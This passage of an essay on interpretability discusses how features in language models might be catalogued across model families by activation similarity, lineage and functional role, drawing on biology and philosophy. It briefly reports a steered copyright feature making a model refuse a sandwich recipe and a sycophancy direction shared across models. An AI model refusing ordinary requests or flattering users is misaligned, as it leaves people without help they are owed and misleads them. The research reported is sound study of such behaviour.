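Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The OpenAI model had a feature for identifying itself as ChatGPT and another for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. The DeepSeek model had a party-alignment feature like Qwen's. They present this as a replication in a separate Chinese model, but that model started from Qwen3 weights, so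 it may have inherited the feature. Its training on DeepSeek's outputs could also have contributed.

A catalogue of features common to most models would miss all of these features, which an auditor would want to know about. The broad party-alignment feature appeared in every training run of the crosscoder, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four out of five. But these features don't show how much families differ overall. The researchers decided in advance how many latents to reserve for each model, and most of those latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

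"Exclusive" also refers only to how a model represents something. Llama knows about the Chinese Communist Party, but it doesn't seem to have a matching direction with the same effect. Since each comparison covered one model per family, some of these features may belong to a single release rather than the whole family. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from.

Other features do appear across model families. The same researchers took a direction for sycophancy from Llama, translated it into Qwen's coordinates using the shared part of the dictionary, and got very similar behaviour, which inherited weights can't explain.

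### Following a feature through training

Developers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers trace a feature directly from one stage of training to the next. Researchers can train a single crosscoder on several checkpoints, so that each latent has a vector for every checkpoint. If the lengths of a latent's vectors at five successive checkpoints are 0, 0.1, 0.7, 1 and 1, the feature formed mostly between the second and third. Researchers can also train a dictionary for each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's dictionary, and then match features between neighbouring dictionaries.

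Small changes can add up over a long chain of matches. If a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.95 with its predecessor at each step, and the changes are unrelated, the cosine between the first direction and the one ten steps later is about 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. After 50 steps it is about 0.08. A researcher therefore also has to check whether the latent still fires on the same kind of text.

A chain of matched concepts can also break within a single training stage. Specht and colleagues matched concepts between Tulu 3's supervised and preference-trained versions, leaving a concept unmatched if every candidate was too different. Most matches made sense at layer 14, but at layer 15 more concepts had no match, and one of the highest-ranked matches paired a concept for the beginnings of names with one for equality symbols.

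Biologists face a similar choice in classifying cells. They usually build an atlas by measuring gene activity in many cells, grouping similar ones and naming the groups. In *A reference cell tree will serve science better than a reference cell atlas* (2023), Silvia Domcke and Jay Shendure argued that this method makes the names of cell types ad hoc. They proposed a tree that follows how cells develop from the fertilised egg and includes both observed states and inferred lineages. Biologists could add newly discovered types to the tree without redrawing the rest.

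Olah and colleagues suggested the periodic table as a model for classifying visual features, but Domcke and Shendure later rejected the same model for classifying cells. A tree of features would instead show when each one formed during training and which earlier features it split from. For example, the three base64 latents in Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionary might turn out to be branches of one feature that formed earlier.

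The cell tree also works across individuals. Liver cells in two mice come from different fertilised eggs, but they have the same place on the tree because both mice develop in nearly the same way. Features from separately trained models could likewise share a place on a tree if the models formed them in a similar order. The analogy is weaker for models, because mice inherit a common developmental programme, while only similar data and training methods would make separately trained models develop alike.

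### Working out who a model's parents are

When developers don't say where a model came from, researchers can try to infer it. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics, treating a prompt as a gene and the possible continuations as its variants. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that two models give to continuation a of prompt g, the similarity of the models is

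S = ΣP₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √(ΣP₁(a|g)² × ΣP₂(a|g)²)

where each sum runs over all prompts and continuations. The distance between them is −log S. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible continuations. If one model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other gives each 0.5, S is 0.86 and the distance is 0.15. A standard algorithm called neighbour joining then builds a tree from the distances. With 128 prompts and 32 samples for each, the method needs 4,096 short queries per model and no access to the weights.

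Yax and colleagues tested the method on five models descended from Mistral 7B whose ancestry was public, and recovered the family tree exactly. With a different set of prompts, they got the right branches but the wrong root. In a larger test with 111 open and 45 closed models, most families formed clusters, but OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model mixed together, probably because they were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The method is phenetic, meaning that it builds its tree from overall similarity, and it can't separate the effects of inherited weights from those of shared data. It also puts every model at the tip of a branch, even one that is the ancestor of others.

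Yax and colleagues left out one model family at a time and predicted its benchmark scores from its similarity to other models. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true scores. This is encouraging, but benchmark scores are weak evidence of which features a model has.

Other results suggest that it's easier to find a model's closest relative than to sort all models into families. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) matched each of 163 models to the one with the most similar distribution of single-token outputs. The match came from the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. But when the researchers cut the full tree into 19 groups, the groups hardly matched the real families.

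Overall similarity of activations can be an even worse guide to shared lineage. *FNF* (2026) reports scores from centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B scored 0.91 out of 1, although they come from different developers. The measure also failed to identify the common origin of models that reused Mistral's weights in a modified structure.

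Researchers need an asymmetric measure to work out which of two related models is the parent. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) used the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples, and that the model's descendants mostly keep this increase. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on maths to make model A, and then fine-tunes A on law to make model B. B has improved on both subjects compared with the base model, but only on law compared with A. In the other direction, A performs worse than B on law. These differences make A the best candidate for B's parent.

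Their method, TRACE-Edge, scores every ordered pair of models in this way and picks the tree with the highest total. On 25 trees of seven or nine models each, it identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with 13% to 17% for random guesses. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers had the actual training examples and every model in the tree.

If the weights are public, researchers can compare them directly. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes one way to do this using only the released weight files.

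### Separate origins, mixed parents and missing records

The most serious objection to grouping by lineage is that separately trained models have no common ancestor in their weights. In *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*, Kist (2026) applies terms such as homology and convergence to neural networks, but notes that networks don't evolve through inheritance as organisms do. His examples of homology are designs that share a blueprint, such as the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. A shared blueprint doesn't pass on trained features, and Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba suggests design has little effect on which features a small model learns.

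On a strict view, the French features of Llama and Qwen are therefore convergent, and a catalogue based only on lineage would list them separately even if they fired on the same text. Readers also couldn't use it to predict anything about a model trained from scratch on undisclosed data.

One reply is that grouping by lineage could cover a large share of new models, because most aren't trained from scratch. Yax and colleagues say that a few hundred language models appear every day on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and that most new models inherit weights or data from existing models. But the models that matter most to auditors are often new flagship models, which developers usually train from random weights.

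Another reply is to treat shared data as a kind of ancestor. This helps predict which features a model will have, as the results on Mandarin suggest, but not their directions. It also changes what lineage means, because two models that form a French feature after training on French text have each developed it separately, as sharks and dolphins developed similar body shapes, rather than inheriting it, as mammals inherited hair.

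Models made by merging or distillation can have several parents, so they don't fit on a tree. Ogawa and colleagues leave merged models out for this reason. A catalogue could record every parent and whether it supplied weights, outputs or data, much as biologists can record genes that bacteria acquired from unrelated neighbours. The predictions would become less certain, though, because averaging a model that has a refusal feature with a sibling that lacks it may weaken or remove the feature.

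Lineage records are often missing or unreliable. Ogawa and colleagues point out that developers on model-sharing platforms don't have to name a model's parent, and that the platforms have no way to verify the parent they name. Inferred ancestry can also be disputed. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) presents evidence that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE came from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, based on a correlation of 0.927 between statistical patterns in their attention weights. Huawei denied this and said it had developed the model independently.

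Inferring a model's lineage helps most when the model is closed. Researchers usually can't see a closed model's activations, so a parent inferred from its outputs may be one of the few grounds for predicting its features. If they have access to the weights, they can run the model and record its activations, so knowing the parent mainly saves time.

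## The case for grouping features by what they do in the model

Activation similarity and lineage can help predict whether a model has a feature and when it fires, but people who look up a feature often want to know what will happen if they change it. An engineer who wants a model to stop switching into Chinese needs a latent whose removal prevents the switch, and removing a latent that fires on Chinese text may not do that. Grouping by functional role puts features together if changing them has the same effect, regardless of their lineage or which inputs activate them. Biologists similarly put unrelated enzymes in one class if they speed up the same reaction.

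### Measuring a feature's effects

The most direct way to measure a feature's role is to change its activation and see how the model's predictions for the next token change. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures the size of the change as

δ = ‖p_steered − p_base‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens, averaged over a set of prompts. If amplifying a latent moves 30% of the probability from English words to French ones, δ is 0.6. This measures how large an effect is but not what kind of effect it is. To compare two latents, a researcher could list the change for each token and correlate the two lists, as others have done with activations.

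A feature in the middle of a model may affect the output only through later features, so researchers can also measure its effect on those. Suppose a later latent for French verb endings has an activation of 2.0, which falls to 0.5 when an experimenter sets an earlier French latent to zero. The earlier latent's effect on the later one is then 1.5. Comparing such effects across models is harder, because researchers first have to match the later latents between models, and any mistakes in the matching make the comparison less accurate.

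Behaviour is the measure closest to what users care about. An experimenter removes or amplifies a feature, lets the model write whole answers, and counts how many change. Removal can understate a feature's role, because if two features do the same job, removing either one alone may change nothing. The effect of amplification depends on its strength. *Look Before You Steer* reports that in one 9-billion-parameter model, 46% of the tested features at layer 36 produced no response even at the highest strength, compared with 2.7% at layer 20. A catalogue entry that lists "no effect" would therefore have to give the strength tested.

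### Detecting a concept and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each latent two scores, one for how well it reflects the input and one for how well it controls the output. Both scores start from a list ℓ of the 20 tokens that the latent's direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output layer, a shortcut called the logit lens. The input score is

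S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

where T is the set of tokens on which the latent fires most strongly. For the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent strongly. They then find the token from ℓ that ranks highest in the model's predictions. If it has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, then

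P = (1 − r/V) × p

S_out = P(with the latent amplified) − P(without)

For a highly ranked token the first factor is nearly 1, so the output score is roughly the increase in the token's probability.

One latent at layer 8 of a small Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately didn't make the model write about anything primary, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A latent at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consists of forms of "hair", and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

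The first latent probably carries the information that the current word is "primary", which later layers use to predict the next word, often "school". Amplifying the latent therefore works like inserting "primary" into the input, rather than making the model write the word. Similarly, a latent that detects French might help a model translate a French sentence into English without making it write French.

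The "primary" latent has a functional role despite its low output score. The score means only that amplifying the latent doesn't promote the tokens on its own list, and δ would probably reflect the effect on "school". Arad and colleagues' distinction is useful for choosing latents to steer with, but it doesn't fully classify what latents do.

The researchers scored 100 random latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. This could help a catalogue, because Wang and colleagues found that matching latents usually sit at similar relative depths, so a latent's relative depth roughly predicts its role. But latents in the layers between tended to score low on both measures, and many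 researchers, including Templeton and colleagues and Minder and colleagues, train their dictionaries on those layers.

Steering worked better on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, when Arad and colleagues dropped latents with output scores below 0.1. The average benchmark score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of the larger model's chat version and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. They describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing against lower scores that AxBench's makers had reported for sparse autoencoders. Prompting the model scored about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports, across several methods and tasks, that choosing latents only by how well their activations track a behaviour does not give the best possible steering.

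These results are the best argument for including functional role in a catalogue. Two latents can fire on the same text and do different things when amplified, and Ognev and colleagues found only moderate agreement between models in the effects of their shared latents. However, to assign a new latent to a functional group, a user must test its effects or infer them from something else, and a user who has tested them no longer needs the catalogue to predict them. A catalogue should therefore help users predict a latent's role, but it often can't rely on role as evidence for its predictions.

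### Similar representations, different answers

If similar activation guaranteed similar function, models with similar internal representations should reason in similar ways. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this on 16 chat models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. To compare representations, they used centred kernel alignment:

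CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the two models' activations at the last token of each problem, with one row per problem and each column's average subtracted. As before, the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the models arrange the problems identically, apart from rotation and overall scale.

They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Similarity averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it across the 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models. In the middle layers, similarity was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906).

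The models were also more similar on hard problems, which at most four of the 14 solved, than on easy ones, which at least ten solved, with scores of 0.897 for hard problems and 0.830 for easy ones. Mathematics was the exception, at 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

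The study is good evidence that models with a high overall similarity score can still give different answers. It is weaker evidence about individual features, because the score compares whole sets of activations. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 on average, while trained ones scored 0.612, so a high score may not reflect anything the models learned. The drop to 0.274 also depends heavily on where the researchers divided the layers, since another of their comparisons gave a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) explains that overall scores can mislead partly because models arrange inputs in broadly similar ways but differ much more in which similar inputs they place closest together.

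Usama and Chang also argue that models share information that they hardly use. A classifier trained on one model's activations predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly. Removing the directions it relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test with more problems. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the classifier had found little information about correctness, and the small effect of removing it isn't surprising.

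### Two procedures for the same sums

Function is easier to compare in small networks trained on a single mathematical task, because researchers can often work out the whole calculation. A common task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number n. Clock hours work this way with n = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

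Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add with n = 59 and found two procedures. Both place each number a at a point on a circle:

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n

The whole number k sets how far round the circle each number is from the next, and a network usually has several circles with different values of k.

The clock procedure adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because cos(w(a + b)) equals cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb. The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

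The pizza procedure averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies on a line at half the summed angle, so doubling the midpoint's angle gives the sum. The network can do the doubling without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Its score for each candidate is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

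On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock procedure adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The pizza procedure finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which is at 15°, and doubles that angle to get 30°. But the midpoint is only 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, so it has no angle at all. A network can compensate by using other circles, on which the same two numbers aren't opposite.

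Zhong and colleagues' two main example networks differed in their attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer combines information from different tokens. The network with ordinary attention seemed to use the clock procedure, and the one with fixed, uniform attention the pizza procedure. In the pizza network, each candidate's score responded almost identically to small changes in the two inputs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.33 in the clock network. When the researchers kept only one circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. As they gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock.

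Both networks gave the right answer to every sum, so they have the same role if role means only the final output. But we can predict from their procedures that they will fail differently. With only one circle left, the pizza network got every sum wrong when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

### The number of kinds depends on the description

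*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studies a larger family of tasks based on groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two operations and has to predict the result of combining them. A matrix can represent each operation, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their operations. Every finite group has a limited list of basic matrix representations, and for modular addition these are essentially the circles with different values of k.

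The researchers trained networks of two designs on seven mathematical groups, with four random seeds each. They concluded that every network multiplied matrices representing the group's elements, but that networks trained on the same group often used different representations. In 50 runs on the group of rearrangements of five objects, even the number of representations varied. They call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they share specific features.

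In one network they studied, 119 of the 128 neurons handled a single representation. About 77% of the variance in these neurons' activations depended on just one input or the other, and 11% reflected the product of the two matrices. Removing the parts that depended on just one input didn't change the network's loss, but removing the product raised it from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Anyone who matched these neurons by activation would mostly be matching parts that don't affect the answer.

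Researchers then disagreed about what these networks were doing. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and concluded that the networks use the group's subgroups, which are smaller groups within it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both accounts were incomplete and proposed one that combines them. They tested it by writing a program that uses the explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Functional groups will probably be harder to settle in language models, which are much larger than these networks.

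Two papers from 2025 by overlapping teams argue that the clock and pizza procedures are the same procedure. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare this procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron narrows the answer to a rough set of numbers, and neurons on several circles together identify a single number. The theory predicts that a number of circles roughly proportional to the logarithm of n is enough, which fits what the researchers found across many values of n.

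This description groups features that activation similarity would keep apart. In the idealised form of these neurons, two neurons on different circles have zero correlation over all pairs of numbers, measured before the cut-off at zero. Yet relabelling the numbers gives both the same wave pattern, and they do the same job in the calculation.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined all the first-layer neurons for one circle together. In the example clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, the neurons' inputs formed nearly the same flat disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. This is the disc of midpoints that the pizza procedure uses. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two types of attention also produced neurons with very similar preferred inputs. Moisescu-Pareja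 and colleagues conclude that the clock procedure is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and the disc is a flattened projection of it.

This is strong evidence that the first layers are alike, but it doesn't by itself remove the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in how the networks respond to their inputs and where they fail. The newer view also hasn't fully replaced the older one, since *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) still describes clock and pizza as two algorithms.

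How many kinds of network there are therefore depends on how finely one describes their role:

| Description of the role | Number of kinds |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct sum | One |
| Follows McCracken and colleagues' general template | One |
| Forms a disc or a torus in the first layer | Two |
| Scores answers by the clock or the pizza formula | Two, plus networks without clean circles |
| Uses a particular set of three circles | 3,654 |

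The last number is the number of ways to choose three circles from the 29 distinct ones available when n is 59. A coarse description covers more models but predicts less about each one. If we know only that a new network adds modulo 59, we can guess that it has several circles but not which ones.

Some tasks allow a more precise prediction. For rearrangements of five objects, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated before training that a network should use one of two 16-dimensional parts of its 120-dimensional embedding space. All 20 networks favoured the same one. At the end of training, the median network had 90.5% of its embedding's squared size in that part, compared with 13% by chance. Eight of the 20 reached only 33% to 58% and still learned the task, so the prediction was incomplete. The method also doesn't work for tasks without an algebraic structure,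 which probably rules out most of what a language model does.

Language models may also solve a familiar task in an unexpected way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B handles months, days and hours by adding in base 10 and then converting the result. To find the month six months after August, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to 2, or February. Small networks trained only on modular addition do both steps at once. We therefore can't tell which features a model uses just from knowing that it can do a task. But Llama reuses the same addition mechanism for several subjects, so a catalogue entry based on what the mechanism does could be used to predict its effects in all of them.

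### Jade and the limits of functional kinds

Even a well-defined functional group may not support any predictions beyond its definition. Philosophers have discussed this problem under the name multiple realization, the idea that physically different things can play the same role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be one kind of state in a mammal's brain and another in a computer or an extraterrestrial. From the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor used this idea to argue that psychology can't be reduced to physics. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* compares multiple realization to software, since computers with different hardware can all copy a file.

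Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, drew a very different conclusion, using the example of jade. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people long treated as one substance. If someone tested only jadeite, the results would be no evidence about nephrite, even though both are called jade. Kim argued that the same is true of psychological kinds with many physical forms, which would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock quotes this phrase in *Emergence Unscathed* and rejects the argument.

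A catalogue could easily contain entries like jade, which is one name for two different minerals. Pizza networks and clock networks, for example, both do modular addition but use different algorithms. If the catalogue's entry for modular addition were based entirely on pizza networks, researchers might find that every example fails on pairs of numbers it represents on opposite sides of a circle, and wrongly expect clock networks to fail on them too.

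Fodor replied in 1997 that jade is a poor comparison. He argued that some functional kinds support reliable generalisations despite their physical differences, and that only research can show which ones do. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* argues that the evidence for multiple realization is much weaker than Fodor assumed. If multiple realization is less common than he thought, things with the same function will more often share a mechanism, and function will predict more. The work on modular addition gives this some support, since the two procedures now look more alike than they did in 2023.

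Another response is to divide the kind, for example into human pain and octopus pain, or into clock addition and pizza addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* lists arguments about how to draw such types among the most important replies by defenders of reduction. Narrower groups should support more predictions about their members, but they cover fewer models. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticised the assumption that a broad explanation is always better than a detailed one. His criticism seems right for a catalogue too, because an engineer steering a model may need to know only a feature's effect, while someone trying to predict the model's failures needs to know the mechanism.

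Kim's objection is strongest against predictions about internal structure and weaker against predictions that depend on the role itself. A carver can rely on both kinds of jade being tough, even though they are different minerals. Researchers could test whether a functional group of features is similarly useful by defining it with one set of effects and checking another. For example, they could group latents that, when amplified, make models refuse English requests, then see whether they also cause refusals in Chinese. If they usually do, membership in the group predicts effects that weren't used to define it.

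### Current effects and the reasons a feature formed

The word "function" can refer to what a part does now or to what it was selected for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Training is the equivalent of natural selection for features, because it strengthens those whose effects reduce the loss. Removing or amplifying a feature in a finished model shows only its current effects.

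A feature's current effects can differ from the role it originally formed to play. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had three extra circles that worked best for exactly the pairs of numbers that its main circles handled badly. The extra circles could get only 17% of sums right by themselves and had little influence on the final answers. The researchers suspect that they formed early in training to correct errors, then lost most of their influence as the network improved. If that is right, they resemble vestigial organs, and their current effects would be a poor guide to why they exist.

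Fine-tuning can also give an existing feature a new use. A base model might learn to detect threats because this helps it predict how people respond to them. If a developer then trains the model to refuse threatening requests, the same feature might trigger refusals. A catalogue that copied the base model's functional entry would miss this new effect, even if the feature still fired on the same text.

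The reasons a feature formed are more useful for predicting a model that nobody has run. If we know a model's training data and objective, we can try to work out which features would have reduced its loss. Jeong and colleagues did this exactly for a very simple task, but for a language model we can only do it roughly. Even if we can predict that the model will have a feature for French, we still don't know what will happen if someone amplifies it.

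The effects of steering are especially hard to predict from training. To compute their output score, Arad and colleagues add ten times the strongest activation among the latents on the prompt, which may be far outside the normal range of the latent being steered. Training rewards useful effects at the activations that normally occur, so the effects of much higher ones may be accidental. A catalogue should therefore record the effect of removing a feature while the model processes ordinary text separately from the effect of amplifying it, because the effect of removal is more likely to carry over to a model trained for a similar purpose.

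## The case for keeping several groupings in one catalogue

The three grouping rules suit different tasks, so a catalogue can include all of them. It could give each feature separate links for similarity, descent and role, and users could follow the ones relevant to their question. Philosophers have defended this arrangement for the sciences in general, and molecular biologists already use something close to it.

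### Kinds that cut across each other

Some philosophers have held that natural kinds must form a hierarchy, in which two kinds can overlap only if one contains the other. *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories* (Khalidi, 1998) gives a counterexample. Fleas and flies are insects, and fleas and tapeworms are parasites, but neither group contains all three animals. Zoologists who study ancestry need the first group, while parasitologists, who study how organisms live on their hosts, need the second.

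One objection is that groups defined by function aren't real kinds. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought this about poisons, which he said have little in common except that they can kill people who swallow them. But Khalidi points out that parasitologists have discovered things about parasites that aren't part of the definition, for example that particular triggers start each stage of a parasite's development inside its host. Researchers would have to make similar discoveries about a functional group of features, or the group would be like jade, a single name for two different minerals.

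The philosopher John Dupré goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), he holds that there are countless legitimate ways to sort the world into kinds, depending on what we want to know, and that these kinds are still real. Franklin-Hall (2015) notes in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* that this doesn't make every grouping acceptable. Khalidi expects categories to have clear criteria and pass the usual tests of prediction and explanation. Categories that fail can't be justified by saying that they serve a different interest. By that standard, a feature catalogue should drop any type of link that doesn't improve some prediction.

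### Why the groupings might often agree

Richard Boyd's account of kinds suggests that one link would be a good guide to the others when some mechanism makes them occur together. For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of such a mechanism, and no single property is essential. Members of a species, for example, resemble each other partly because they exchange genes and face the same environment, and individuals that differ too much tend to leave fewer descendants.

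Boyd was writing about things like species, but inherited features fit his account fairly well. A French latent in a base model has a direction, a set of texts on which it fires and some effects on the output. All three will probably persist together through fine-tuning, so researchers can use a descent link to predict that the fine-tuned model's latent shares them. In separately trained models, something else would have to keep these properties together, such as similar training data, and they might occur together less reliably. A catalogue that records each kind of link separately would let researchers measure how reliably they do, for instance by counting how many features matched by activation also have the same effects.

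Boyd's account has several critics. Carl Craver argues that deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same kind is partly a matter of convention. That problem would arise here, because it isn't obvious whether training on web text is one mechanism or many. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that the account leaves out many kinds that scientists use. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that the clusters Boyd describes explain some natural kinds but don't define what a natural kind is. Matthew Slater would drop the mechanism and require only that the cluster of properties be stable.

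Slater's version is easier to apply to features, since researchers rarely know why a cluster holds together. But the cause matters for predicting whether a cluster will hold in new models. If shared data produces a cluster, we should expect it to weaken in a model trained on different data, and we couldn't learn this from its stability across existing models.

### Building groups from best matches

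Biologists had to work out how to group genes across species when the first complete genomes appeared in the mid-1990s. *A Genomic Perspective on Protein Families* (Tatusov, Koonin and Lipman, 1997) compared all 17,967 proteins from five bacteria, one archaeon and yeast to find orthologs, the genes that separated when species split.

For each protein, the researchers looked up the most similar protein in every other genome. Suppose protein A's best match in a second genome is B, and the best match for both A and B in a third genome is C. The three proteins then form a triangle, the smallest possible cluster. Triangles that share a side merge into larger clusters. After some manual checking and splitting, the researchers had 720 clusters of orthologous groups (COGs), which covered 37% of the genes.

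The matches didn't have to be mutual. If a gene has duplicated in one species, both copies may have the same best match in another species, but that gene can have only one of them as its own best match. Some later databases are stricter, such as *eggNOG 6.0*, which covers 12,535 organisms and builds its triangles from reciprocal best matches.

A triangle doesn't require a minimum similarity, so the method can find orthologs that have changed a lot as well as those that have hardly changed. Tatusov and colleagues estimated that a third match would complete a triangle by chance only about once in a thousand cases. They also required proteins from at least three distant lineages, and counted the two closely related *Mycoplasma* bacteria as one.

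Researchers could build clusters of latents in the same way, using activation correlation instead of sequence similarity. Complex features, which often correlate only moderately, could then join a cluster without researchers having to choose a threshold. A base model and its chat version should count as one lineage, because their agreement is mostly inherited. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, a random match would complete a triangle about once in 25,000 cases, but that figure covers only random errors. If the test text contains fur mainly on dogs, a fur latent and a dog latent could match in every pair of models and form a complete triangle.

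The method also worked when Tatusov and colleagues added a new genome, that of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. They placed 813 of its proteins, about half, in 453 existing clusters and 143 new ones. This gave them more than 100 predictions of function that the original analysis of the genome had missed.

### One enzyme in three databases

The yeast protein GRS1 shows how different groupings can coexist. It attaches the amino acid glycine to a transfer RNA, a molecule that carries amino acids to where the cell builds proteins.

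Tatusov and colleagues put GRS1 in a cluster called COG0423, with a second yeast protein, GRS2, and proteins from the archaeon and both *Mycoplasma* species. The cluster's record also lists the species with no member, including *E. coli*. Since *E. coli* also has to attach glycine to tRNA, a biologist who sees it on that list has reason to look for a different enzyme, and *E. coli* does have one. Tatusov and colleagues thought this enzyme was unrelated to GRS1. *Structural Insights into the Polyphyletic Origins of Glycyl tRNA Synthetases* links the bacterial type to the enzyme for another amino acid, alanine, and concludes that it converged on the same function as the GRS1 type.

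*The Pfam protein families database* describes a collection that groups domains, distinct regions of proteins, by sequence. Biologists build a statistical profile for each family and score new sequences against it. The family that contains GRS1's catalytic domain also includes the enzymes for histidine, proline, serine and threonine, so it is much broader than COG0423. Pfam is now part of InterPro, a larger resource for classifying proteins by sequence. Pfam's families aren't purely phenetic, because similar sequences usually have a common ancestor.

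The Gene Ontology (GO), which earlier researchers used to test the ortholog conjecture, groups genes by what they do. Every GO annotation has four parts: a gene product, a term, a reference and an evidence code, according to *GRS1 / YBR121C Overview* in the yeast genome database SGD. In a table from Mouse Genome Informatics, GRS1 has the term GO:0004820, "glycine-tRNA ligase activity", with the code IMP. IMP means that researchers inferred the function from what happened when they altered the gene, much as researchers studying AI models infer a feature's role by removing it.

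| Grouping | What it puts with GRS1 | Includes *E. coli*'s glycine enzyme? |
|---|---|---|
| COG0423 | GRS2 and counterparts in three other species | No |
| Pfam family | Enzymes for glycine and four other amino acids | No |
| GO:0004820 | Any protein that attaches glycine to tRNA | Yes |

GRS2 shows why the evidence code matters. The Yeast Resource Center lists the same function for it, but with the code ISS, which means the function was inferred from sequence similarity. GRS2 doesn't perform this function in normal yeast cells, which grow just as well without it. Copying a label from one latent to a similar one could easily introduce the same mistake into a catalogue of features. But a careful inference can be better than a poor experiment, and the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* cautions against treating the codes as a measure of quality.

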